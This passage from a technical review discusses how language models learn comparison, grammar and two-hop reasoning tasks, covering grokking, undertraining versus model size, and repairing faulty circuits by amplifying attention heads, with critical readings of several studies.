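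Because the regression uses only the model's answers, it can show that the model's choices follow the true areas, but not that the model has a circuit that looks up two areas and compares them.

### Small models with more comparisons

The small models have 12 layers and 163 million parameters. Chan and colleagues trained them from random weights on ordinary text mixed with comparisons in exactly the form of the test prompt, completed with the right answer. They varied the share of comparisons while keeping the total data fixed. The paper gives this total as 1.1 billion tokens, though its appendix lists about one billion, which each model went through twice.

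| Share of comparisons | Tokens of comparisons per pass | Choosing by position | Choosing by true area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | until the end | never |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | until the end | never |
| 0.1% | 1 million | briefly | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | no separate phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency shortcut appeared first in all four settings, peaked at step 200, and had faded by step 1,000. With few or no comparisons, the model then began choosing by position and still did so when training ended at step 7,560. Three runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern.

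All of these models are the same size, so the result is good evidence for undertraining in the sense of too few examples. The researchers interpret it as a critical density of task data, but the number of examples rose along with their share. The 0.01% model was trained on about 200,000 tokens of comparisons in total, while the 0.1% model had already been trained on about 650,000 when its choices began to follow the true areas. The 0.01% model would have needed about 25,000 steps to reach that number, so its training may just have stopped too early. Gu and colleagues extended training to make up for a low share of biographies, and this often didn't help, but nobody has tried it with comparisons.

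The 0.01% model also saw comparisons for only a fraction of the pairs. The countries and territories in the test form 23,220 pairs, but at roughly 20 tokens per sentence, 100,000 tokens contain about 5,000 comparisons. Most of these involved frequently mentioned countries, because the researchers gave the names the same uneven distribution as in ordinary text. Some small countries may hardly have appeared.

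At a share of 1%, each pass includes around 500,000 comparisons, so a model could memorise the answer for most pairs. To test this, the researchers trained another model at that share, leaving out all comparisons of 4,644 randomly chosen pairs. Late in training, its choices on these pairs followed the true areas about as closely as its choices on the others, which memorising individual pairs can't explain.

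The model may still have learned the countries' sizes from the comparisons instead of from facts in the ordinary text. Each country appears in about 170 of the remaining pairs, which is enough for the model to give it a size score and rank it against the others. If the scores are accurate, comparing them is a correct algorithm for this list of countries, but it would not work for a country that appears in no comparison. Chan and colleagues did not hold out whole countries, so they did not test for this. The 0.1% model was not tested on held-out pairs either, so it is harder to rule out that it memorised pairs.

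The frequency shortcut also never disappeared completely. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the larger country was mentioned more often than the smaller one. They had mostly learned to use the true areas, but they had not learned an exact procedure.

### Even and uneven names

In the ordinary text for the small models, the most frequent country had 165,998 mentions and the least frequent had 26. Chan and colleagues selected passages to make a second version in which nearly every country had about 10,000 mentions. They also made a version of the comparisons in which all countries appeared about equally often. They tried all four combinations of even or uneven text with even or uneven comparisons, keeping comparisons at 0.1% of the data.

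When names were evenly distributed in the text, the frequency shortcut was much weaker, and when they were also evenly distributed in the comparisons, it almost vanished. The model then learned to use the true areas sooner and relied on them more than in any other combination. It relied on them least when both distributions were uneven. The pattern was the same for GDP. For people's birth years, the distribution of names in the comparisons mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions most of the people.

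So how well a model learns the task can depend on how the examples are spread, even if its size, its training steps and the share of comparisons stay the same. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with biographies, however, some unevenness shortened the plateau, so an even spread isn't always better. The results may differ because a few familiar names help a model learn where to look for a fact, but also make a shortcut available in a comparison. The selection of passages may also have had an effect, since text that mentions all countries equally often covers different subjects from ordinary text, as the researchers acknowledge.

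### Four sizes of OLMo-2

OLMo-2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training text and thousands of checkpoints. Chan and colleagues applied the regression to 26 checkpoints of each of four models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They added no comparisons of their own to the training text.

All four models relied first on the frequency shortcut and then on position. The 32B model's choices began to follow the true areas after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13B model's after about a trillion. In the 1B and 7B models, the true areas had almost no influence at any checkpoint.

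The 7B model got 68% of comparisons right after 17 billion tokens, 46% after 101 billion and 65% at the end of pretraining. It moved from a shortcut based on frequency, which is usually right, to one based on position, which is no better than chance. This would be unlikely if the task had much effect on the loss, so ordinary text probably contains few sentences where comparing countries helps predict the next word.

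Even the 32B model has not learned an exact procedure. At its last checkpoint, it chose the larger country in both orders for 78% of pairs and the smaller one in both orders for 9%. For the remaining 13%, its answer depended on the order. It did worse on some of the study's eight other comparison tasks. When asked which of two universities has more students, it still chose whichever came first for 37% of pairs.

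These other tasks also help to confirm the frequency shortcut. The researchers asked each of the nine questions in both directions, for example which country is larger and which is smaller. At the 32B model's first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 versions. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the right answer does not fully explain the result.

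### The same compute with different results

The 32B model switched after fewer tokens than the 13B model, but each token costs more computing power in a larger model. The usual estimate for the number of operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training calculates the gradient. Chan and colleagues do not compare the models in this way. The compute figures in this table come from applying the formula to their token counts and the rounded model sizes:

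| Model | Tokens at the switch | Compute at the switch | Tokens at the last checkpoint | Compute at the last checkpoint | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | – | – | 4.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²² | 61% |
| 7B | – | – | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 65% |
| 13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 5.0 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 74% |
| 32B | 0.4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²² | 5.0 trillion | 9.6 × 10²³ | 85% |

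The 13B and 32B models switched at almost the same compute, about 8 × 10²² operations. The match is partly luck, because the checkpoints are far apart. The 13B model's previous checkpoint was at 697 billion tokens and the 32B model's at 302 billion, so both could have switched as early as about 6 × 10²² operations. These two models alone would suggest that only total compute matters, so a smaller model can make up for its size by training on proportionally more text.

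The 7B model tests that idea. If it is right, the model should have switched after about 1.9 trillion tokens, when it reached 7.8 × 10²² operations. It still had not switched at its last checkpoint, at 3.896 trillion tokens, when it had used about twice the compute at which the larger models switched. That token count agrees with the 3.90 trillion that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives for the model's pretraining. The 1B model can't test the idea because it ended with less than half the necessary compute.

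This is evidence for model size over undertraining as the explanation, but a factor of two may not settle the matter. A small model gains less and less from each extra token, so at equal compute it can still be behind. If the switch depends on how well a model predicts text in general, the 7B model would have to reach the loss that the 13B model had when it switched. That would take more than ten trillion tokens, according to the loss formula that Huang and colleagues start from and assuming that compute is best spent at 20 tokens per parameter. The estimate is rough, but it means that the 7B model could still count as undertrained by Huang and colleagues' definition.

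The models differ in more than size. Walsh and colleagues trained the 13B model with three times the 7B model's peak learning rate and twice its batch size. The 13B and 32B models have equally wide residual streams, at 5,120 numbers per position, but have 40 and 64 layers respectively. The 7B model has a narrower stream and only 32 layers, so its failure could be due to width, depth or the training settings.

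The study has only one training run of each size, so another 7B run might have switched. The size comparison covers only the question about country area. The researchers also did not change the training data of any of the large models, so they have no direct evidence that the smaller models failed because ordinary text contains few comparisons.

### Does a 7B model lack the capacity?

Chan and colleagues conclude that at 1 and 7 billion parameters "the model lacks the capacity to learn the task". Taken literally, this conflicts with the results from their own small models. A model with 163 million parameters, about a fortieth of the 7B model's size, learned to compare areas when 0.1% of its data was comparisons. It began to do so after about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute the larger models needed.

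Storage capacity can't be the problem either. The 23,220 pairs correspond to 216 countries, and ranking that many takes $\log_2(216!)$, or about 1,400 bits. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits per parameter for memorised labels. At that rate, fewer than 2,000 parameters would be enough to store the ranking.

The small model had an easier job because its training data contained the test question with the answer. The 7B model had to learn the areas from scattered facts and infer that the question calls for a comparison. The capacity claim makes more sense if it means that other tasks took up the 7B model's capacity. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar in their discussion when they write that a model needs enough signal about the task relative to its capacity. Training the 7B model on text with extra comparisons would test this directly.

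Other work suggests that models of this size can often give the relevant numbers but fail to use them in comparisons. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten finished models to compare rivers, cities, countries and other things, and separately asked for the values being compared, such as length or population. In general, the models would have been right more often if their comparisons had matched the numbers they gave. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing.

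The finished 7B version of OLMo-2 was especially sensitive to the order of the two names. When its own numbers and the shortcuts both supported an answer, it often changed that answer after the researchers swapped the names. A regression using only position, popularity and word associations predicted 81% of its choices about which country has more people, the highest of the ten models, compared with 72% for the 32B version. These models had been further trained to follow instructions, and Lehmann and colleagues did not ask about area. But their results suggest that the 7B model mainly lacks the step that compares stored values, rather than the values themselves.

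Models of about this size can learn that step at least partly. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama3-8B which of two people was born first, using only people whose birth years it could give correctly. It was right 76% of the time with the best of ten wordings, but only half the time with the worst. They found a direction in its activations that tracked birth years. Shifting one person's activations along this direction changed the model's answer much more often than a random shift did, so the model uses the stored years when it compares.

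Llama3-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as OLMo-2 7B and more than the roughly ten trillion that the loss formula suggests a 7B model would need. The comparison is evidence against a fixed size limit between 7 and 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that OLMo-2 7B would have switched with longer training, because the training text and the task were different.

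## Whether grokking happens in language models

Ordinary pretraining rarely repeats a text, so the training loss is almost always measured on text the model hasn't trained on yet. This makes it in effect a test loss, so the gap between training and test loss that marks grokking in small networks can't appear.

Something like grokking could still happen, because phrases, facts and short sums recur in different texts. A model could memorise these first and learn the rule behind them later. To look for this, researchers have to redefine when a model has fitted its training data and what counts as an unseen example.

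### Flat losses and late benchmark gains

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, use "grokking" to mean that benchmark scores start to rise long after the loss on related training texts has levelled off. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each layer has many separate MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

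They dated memorisation separately for each text. They drew 10,000 texts from the pretraining data in each of four domains: maths, code, commonsense and chemistry. If $\ell_i(t)$ is the model's loss on text $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the final checkpoint, the text counts as memorised from the first checkpoint after which it always satisfies

$$\ell_i(t) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell_i(t) - \ell_i(T)| \le 0.05$$

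They set $\varepsilon$ in each domain so that 20–25% of the texts qualified before the end of training.

The researchers tested each checkpoint on benchmarks to measure generalisation. Raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so they first fine-tuned each one briefly, training only a small set of added weights. Benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many texts, and maths and code required far more than the other two domains. The researchers also grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the benchmark questions by when it started to answer them consistently. They then paired text and question groups with similar content. In the four maths pairs they show, the loss on the texts levelled off before accuracy on the questions rose, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

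"Memorised" has a loose meaning here. For the chemistry texts, the researchers tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 22%, and a loss of 2.0 means 14%. A model that had memorised a text word for word would give nearly every token a probability close to 100%. A text can meet the criterion before the model has reached it in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects what the model has learned from other texts, and that earlier researchers might have called it generalisation.

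The sharp rises in accuracy are partly a product of the grouping. If a group contains only questions that the model answers consistently from a certain checkpoint onwards, the group's average accuracy has to rise sharply near that checkpoint. The fine-tuning is also a problem because, as Muckatira and colleagues argue, it makes it unclear whether the gains come from pretraining alone.

The model keeps changing internally while the loss on these texts stays flat. The researchers defined a text's *pathway* as the list of experts that the router weighted most heavily in each layer. They measured the difference between two pathways by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Early in training, nearly all texts had the same pathway. The pathways then diverged, and after the loss had levelled off, those of texts in the same domain became more alike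 again, mostly in the early layers. Comparing maths texts with code texts showed no such trend, so a general drift in the router is an unlikely explanation. The selection of experts for each text also came to change more smoothly from one layer to the next.

Both measures correlate strongly with benchmark accuracy. Across the four domains, the correlation ranges from −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between pathways and from 0.92 to 0.99 for smoothness, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss. But the calculation includes only checkpoints after accuracy had begun to rise. The rank correlations for maths and commonsense, 0.949 and 0.975, are exactly the values that four or five checkpoints would give if they were in perfect order apart from one or two tied pairs, so these results probably rest on no more than five points. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily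 during training correlate strongly, so the number of training steps might predict accuracy just as well as the pathway measures do.

The study's results support the conclusion that a model's abilities can keep improving after its loss on some of the relevant texts has stopped falling, but not the stronger conclusion that a generalising circuit replaced a memorising one. To show that, the researchers would have had to find components that the model needed for these texts early on and could later do without, and they did not switch any components off. The routes could be similar because the model had begun to reuse an algorithm, or because each of its heuristics had come to cover more texts.

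### Phrases the model has seen

Muckatira and colleagues define the two sets of examples by exposure. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a single error. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

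From each pair, the researchers extracted the shortest phrases that contain the error and the words that make it an error. For "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", these are "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, the pair was *exposed*, and otherwise it was *unexposed*. The delay is then

$$\Delta t = t_{\text{unexposed}} - t_{\text{exposed}}$$

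where each $t$ is the first checkpoint at which accuracy on that group reaches 80%. The 60-million-parameter model gave these results in three runs:

| Rule | Example | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb (verb changes) | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
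| Subject and verb (noun changes) | students perform / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, – |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

(In the run marked with a dash, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%.)

To check that group sizes did not cause the delay, the researchers shuffled the pairs 1,000 times into random groups of the same sizes. In 13 of the 14 runs with a measurable delay, fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a delay as long as the real one. But these cases were selected from BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs. Most sets dropped out because the model learned them too early or too poorly, or because the error could not be isolated in a short phrase. Six sets qualified, and the researchers left out one of them because it showed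 no delay.

The number of bits needed to encode the grammatical unexposed phrases, which falls as the model predicts them better, dropped mostly during the delay. A few attention heads also changed a great deal. For determiners, the share of attention from the noun back to the determiner rose by 0.81, out of a possible 1, in one early-layer head. The same head had the largest increase for both irregular past forms and the first type of subject–verb agreement, and in both cases it linked a verb to its subject.

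The delay looks as if the model first learns particular phrases and then the rule, but a single general rule could also produce it. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, and a model learns that "students" is plural before it learns this about a rarer noun. The rule would then work on the exposed pairs first, even if the model never memorised phrases. The shuffling does not control for how common the words are. The exposed group also includes phrases that occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some of them first appeared in training only after the model's accuracy on that group had passed 80%.

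The models were also far from fitting their training data. Their training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000, so the delay occurred while the models were still learning rapidly in general. The changes in attention were measured from step 100 onwards, so they also include whatever the model learned about the exposed pairs. For now, late learning is a simpler explanation than grokking.

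The comparison of model sizes is inconclusive. The smallest model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs earlier than the largest on most of the sets. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a model to find general patterns sooner, but they also trained the largest model at half the learning rate, which could explain the difference.

### Two-hop questions after a thousand passes

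A more convincing switch occurs when models train on the same data more than once. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They also trained it on some of the *inferred facts* that follow from two of these facts and leave out the middle term, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". He and colleagues later adopted this design.

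The researchers reserved 5% of the single facts and never used them in an inferred fact during training. They could then test the model on unseen combinations of *familiar* facts, which had appeared in other combinations, and on combinations of *unfamiliar* facts, which the model had seen only on their own.

When the training data had 7.2 inferred facts for each familiar single fact, the model got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps. At that point, its accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar facts was at most 9.2%, and it came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. At a batch size of 512, the model needed roughly 23 passes over the data to fit it and more than 1,100 to generalise.

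The delay depended mainly on the ratio $\phi$ of inferred facts to single facts. A memorising circuit has to store every inferred fact separately. A generalising circuit stores each single fact at most twice, once for use in the first step and once for the second. With $n$ single facts,

$$\frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{N_{\text{gen}}} \ge \frac{(1+\phi)\,n}{2n} = \frac{1+\phi}{2}$$

where $N_{\text{mem}}$ and $N_{\text{gen}}$ are the numbers of facts that the two circuits store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising takes at least 4.1 times as much storage, and at a ratio of 18 at least 9.5 times. Wang and colleagues use the number of stored facts as a stand-in for the weight that each circuit needs. As the efficiency theory of grokking predicts, a higher ratio made the model generalise sooner, and so did stronger weight decay. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved in the same way.

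At a ratio of 18, the delay almost vanished, and the model got 96.7% of the unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. This result is less impressive because the training data at that ratio included about 684,000 of the roughly 722,000 combinations the familiar facts allow, or 95%. At a ratio of 7.2, it included 38%.

When the researchers increased the number of entities from 2,000 to 10,000 and kept the ratio fixed, the delay measured in passes hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters and its size does not, which contradicts the idea of a critical dataset size. But the two views conflict less than this suggests, because a circuit for two-hop questions, unlike the algorithm for modular addition, has to store the facts themselves. Adding entities at a fixed ratio therefore makes the memorising and generalising circuits larger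 in the same proportion.

### The second step forms last

Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens to find the circuit. In the fully trained model, the lower layers look up the first fact and have identified Michelle by the fifth layer. Meanwhile, the model keeps "born in" at the next position. The upper layers combine the two to look up her birth year, 1964.

At an earlier checkpoint, when the model had just fitted its training data, the fifth layer already represented Michelle, but replacing that activation had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew strongly over the long training that followed. The model had therefore been answering without using the middle term, most likely by associating the whole question directly with its answer, and only later built the second step.

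This comes much closer than either pretraining study to showing a memorising circuit being replaced by a generalising one. The intervention shows that the model's answer came to depend on an intermediate result that previously had no effect on it. The researchers infer the memorising circuit from that earlier lack of dependence and did not locate its components, so it is unclear whether the circuit disappeared or the model merely stopped using it.

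### Why unfamiliar facts fail

The model's accuracy on combinations of unfamiliar facts stayed at zero even after two million training steps because of how its circuit stores facts. The lower layers store every individual fact, since the model has to answer questions about each one. The upper layers need a copy of a fact only if it serves as the second step of some training example, and the unfamiliar facts never do. The published version of the paper, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, adds that the model still identifies the right middle term for these questions. It then fails because the upper layers have no copy of the second fact.

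Longer training can't repair this, since no training example pushes the upper layers to store the missing copies. The researchers repaired it by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that any fact stored for the first step was also available for the second. Accuracy on unfamiliar facts then rose, though much more slowly than on familiar ones.

The same researchers found no such failure when the model had to compare two facts. They invented 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each and trained a transformer on the values and some of the comparisons, for example that one person is younger than another. The model again generalised only long after fitting its training data, but this time it also succeeded on entities whose values it had never seen in a comparison. Its circuit looks up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper ones.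 Each value has to be stored in only one place, so the model can compare values that it learned only as separate facts.

The model could also work backwards from comparisons to values. In a harder version of the task, the researchers left out the values of some entities and gave only comparisons between them and others. The fully trained model got 99.3% of the new comparisons right and had worked out most of the missing values, although it was not trained to produce them.

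Whether long training leads to a correct circuit depends on how the task fits the model's layers. In comparison tasks, the circuit covers every entity whose value the model knows. For two-hop questions in an ordinary transformer, the circuit is exact but works on only part of what the model knows, so it is not a correct circuit even after the model has grokked.

### How much evidence a two-hop rule needs

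Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, removed the single facts altogether. Their model sees only three input tokens and an answer,

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are random tables. The model never sees the middle term $b = f_1(x_1, x_2)$ and has no regularity to exploit other than the two-step structure.

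A model can still learn from substitution. Suppose "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" lead to the same answer when followed by "born in", and also when followed by "profession". The model can then treat the two phrases as interchangeable. If it has seen the answer for "Barack's wife" followed by "home town", it can give the same answer for "Malia's mother". The number of shared contexts, $k$, measures the strength of the evidence for the substitution.

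With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples are enough to connect every ordinary test question to some training example through substitutions with $k = 1$, so a perfect learner could in principle answer them all. A GPT-2 model trained on 10,000 examples for 50,000 passes learned questions with strong evidence quickly but improved late on those with weak evidence. On questions that no chain of substitutions reached, its accuracy stayed at the 2% expected from guessing.

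The researchers also proved that the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy on new combinations grows as a fixed power of the number of tokens. The exponent they measured in experiments agrees with the proof, and it stayed the same when they increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It was also the same for Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention.

This is strong evidence that model size doesn't explain failures on this kind of task, because a model 20 times as large still has a growing need for data. It favours undertraining, but mainly in the sense of too few examples. Extra training steps help only with questions that have some support in the data. Chang and colleagues suggest that models fail on rare combinations in ordinary text for the same reason, since the training data contains little evidence for these combinations even when they are technically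 within its range. The task is deliberately stripped down, though. A language model may also use other regularities, such as "mother" working the same way for everyone, which could reduce the data it needs.

### Whether the circuit is worth the wait

If grokking gives a model a general skill, the model should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. He et al. tested this with their models that reuse the same weights in every layer. They continued training these models for about 40,000 steps on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and the two-hop questions that follow from those old facts.

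Models with the intended circuit could often use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. They failed to use new facts in the second step, although they still found the middle term. To do so, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts with others.

This failure is harder to explain than the one Wang and colleagues found, because a model with shared weights doesn't need a second copy of a fact. The model may learn to retrieve a new fact when the name appears in the question, but not when an earlier step has produced an internal version of the name. Shared weights make the fact reachable, but training on combinations may still be necessary to make the two versions of the name interchangeable.

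He and colleagues also found that the delay in the original training had two parts. After fitting its data, the model needed about 200,000 steps to identify the middle term reliably in questions about the reserved facts, and then about 700,000 more to use it consistently. For facts that had appeared in many combinations, the model had formed the same route from question to answer early on. The researchers therefore describe grokking as the slow integration of neglected facts into an existing route rather than the sudden discovery of a new way to reason.

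That interpretation fits their setting better than it fits grokking in general. They used a ratio of 18, at which Wang and colleagues had found almost no delay for familiar facts, so the route had little chance to form late. At lower ratios, the model lacked the second step when it had fitted its data. The experiments do agree that the delay is longest for facts that training rarely combines with others.

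Longer training therefore substitutes for missing data. The models that saw each reserved fact in both positions needed far less training and handled new facts just as well. If someone can supply the missing combinations, waiting for grokking takes about three times as much training and brings no measurable benefit. Otherwise, the long wait may be the only way to reach the same result, but only in an architecture that allows it.

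### What longer pretraining can be expected to bring

The two-hop circuit formed over more than 1,100 passes through a fixed set of examples, and ordinary pretraining doesn't repeat its data that many times. Well-known facts recur thousands of times in different wordings, which might have the same effect, but the combinations of facts that would train the second step are much rarer.

More text should help most with facts that are already common. Each new article about a famous person may combine a fact about them with a second one, which raises the ratio of inferred to single facts. Obscure facts benefit less, because if the text only states someone's birth year directly, training doesn't push the upper layers of an ordinary transformer to store it, however often the sentence appears. A longer run also introduces new obscure facts, which at first don't appear in any combinations. The circuit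 will therefore probably spread slowly from common facts to rarer ones, with no single point at which the model learns to chain facts in general.

The same reasoning suggests that grokking is somewhat more likely for arithmetic, because every sum uses the same few digits. A model does not have to store each new number separately in order to carry. But it needs sums on which its heuristics fail, and further training on the same mixture of text adds these only as often as people happen to write them. Neither pretraining study tested whether a model replaces heuristics with an exact procedure, and OLMoE's late benchmark gains could come from better heuristics.

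Extending a pretraining run should therefore bring gradual gains, including on abilities that barely affect the overall loss. A late switch to an exact algorithm is possible, but no one has observed one in ordinary pretraining. Adding examples that use the neglected facts or digits in the missing role is more likely to help than training for longer.

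## Whether the correct circuit is missing or outvoted

A model can get a task wrong because it has no correct circuit for it, or because it has one but the rest of the model overrides it. In the first case, we need to explain why training never built the circuit, and in the second, why the competing components are still there.

A circuit can be outvoted because every component adds its contribution to the same residual stream. Arithmetic errors already suggested this, since they involved weak support for the right answer more than missing relevant heuristics.

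### Votes on closing parentheses

The most direct evidence comes from a task that requires only counting. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses and has to pick the right one. There is one sub-task for each token, and within a sub-task only the three-digit number varied.

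The researchers used the logit lens to score every attention head, and every neuron likely to affect these tokens, at the last position. A component is correct on a prompt if it gives the right token the highest score of the four. They say a component implements a *sound mechanism* if it is correct on at least 70% of prompts in two or more sub-tasks, and a *faulty* one if it is less reliable.

Requiring two sub-tasks matters because all prompts in a sub-task have the same answer. A head that always favours four parentheses can, without counting anything, get a perfect score on the sub-task where the answer is four.

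Rai and colleagues also found that a few components promoted the right token nearly every time it was needed, but none promoted a token only when it was right. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama-7b promotes a single parenthesis when its activation is negative and both three and four parentheses when it is positive, so it doesn't distinguish three from four.

One attention head in layer 30 of the same model did much better. It favoured the right token on almost 100% of prompts in all four sub-tasks, while the whole model averaged 96%.

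### Amplifying the sound heads

Rai and colleagues think errors occur when many faulty components outweigh a few sound ones. Their method, RASteer, ranks attention heads by the number of sub-tasks they handle and then by a combined score for precision and recall. It multiplies the output of the top heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2. The heads and the factor are the same for all sub-tasks, so the choice can't reveal the answer.

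Let $m$ be the right token's lead over a wrong one, which is negative when the model prefers the wrong one, and let $m_S$ be the part of that lead that comes from the chosen heads. If the contributions simply add up, multiplying those heads by $\alpha$ changes the lead to

$$m' = m + (\alpha - 1)\,m_S$$

If the chosen heads contribute +3 and everything else −4, the model gets the answer wrong by 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$ the heads contribute 4.5, and the right token wins by 0.5. (This ignores the effect of the amplified heads on later layers.)

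GPT-2 XL got every prompt with three or four parentheses wrong. When the researchers amplified ten of its 1,200 heads, it got nearly all of them right. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% accuracy on all sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so the amplified heads were not just making the models favor longer tokens.

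The choice of heads mattered, at least in smaller models. Ranking heads by activation patching worked about as well as RASteer in models with more than a billion parameters, but failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying five additional heads that patching identified at earlier positions cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, two sets of four heads with no heads in common each raised accuracy to about 100%. This last result looks more like several overlapping mechanisms than one correct circuit overridden by the rest of the model.

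The gains were much smaller in arithmetic. Amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 14% to 35% on multiplication and from 25% to 32% on addition. Llama3-8B improved from 82% to 84% on addition, and GPT-2 XL stayed at zero. Arithmetic is a weaker test of whether a circuit is outvoted, because the attention heads mainly move information and the MLPs produce the answer.

### Comparing the seven models

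| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses | Heads accurate on two or more sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

Within the GPT-2 family, larger models have more sound heads, but these don't make up a larger share of the total. The largest model does worst on three parentheses, even though one of its heads is accurate on one, two and three. Larger models generally needed fewer amplified heads for a substantial improvement, and on four parentheses only GPT-2 Small and Medium needed more than ten. So extra size seems to have given the models better components without ensuring that those components determine the answer.

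GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and their best heads have similar precision and recall. Yet amplification fixed only Medium, and Rai and colleagues could not explain why. These scores therefore don't fully capture what makes a circuit recoverable.

The comparison between Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-7b is the most informative about training, although the researchers don't discuss it in these terms. CodeLlama-7b is Llama2-7b after further training, mostly on code, so the two have the same size and architecture. Accuracy on four parentheses rose from 1% in Llama2 to 87% in CodeLlama. The layer-30 head that handles all four sub-tasks in CodeLlama already handled two and three parentheses in Llama2. Further training on relevant data seems to have extended what an existing head could do, which favours undertraining over model size as the explanation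 for this task.

### Repairing other tasks

Several groups have tried similar repairs elsewhere. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) multiplied the outputs of neurons that were more active on a task than on neutral text. They tried 24,192 combinations of task, layer, number of neurons and multiplier, mainly on GPT-2 Medium. When the right token's initial probability was below 7%, amplification raised it by 28% on average and by up to 70%.

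These gains are relative, and the starting probabilities in arithmetic were between 0.3% and 2.6%, so even a 70% increase would leave them below 5%. The validated results cover only GPT-2 Small and Medium, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. They also concede that the method can't distinguish a real ability from a surface pattern.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared a correct and an incorrect written solution to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and found the token that sent the model towards the wrong answer. They then searched for the heads and neurons that most favoured the right continuation when their output was doubled, and trained only those. As one control, they trained all components on the same examples. As another, they used LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights,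 on ordinary solutions.

| Model | Original | Located components | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

In the best case, training only 1.59% of the components raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. But training all the components gave nearly the same result in every model, so most of the benefit comes from the training examples rather than from finding the right circuit. The test problems also came from the same 100 templates as the training problems. Because this method changes the weights, an improvement doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

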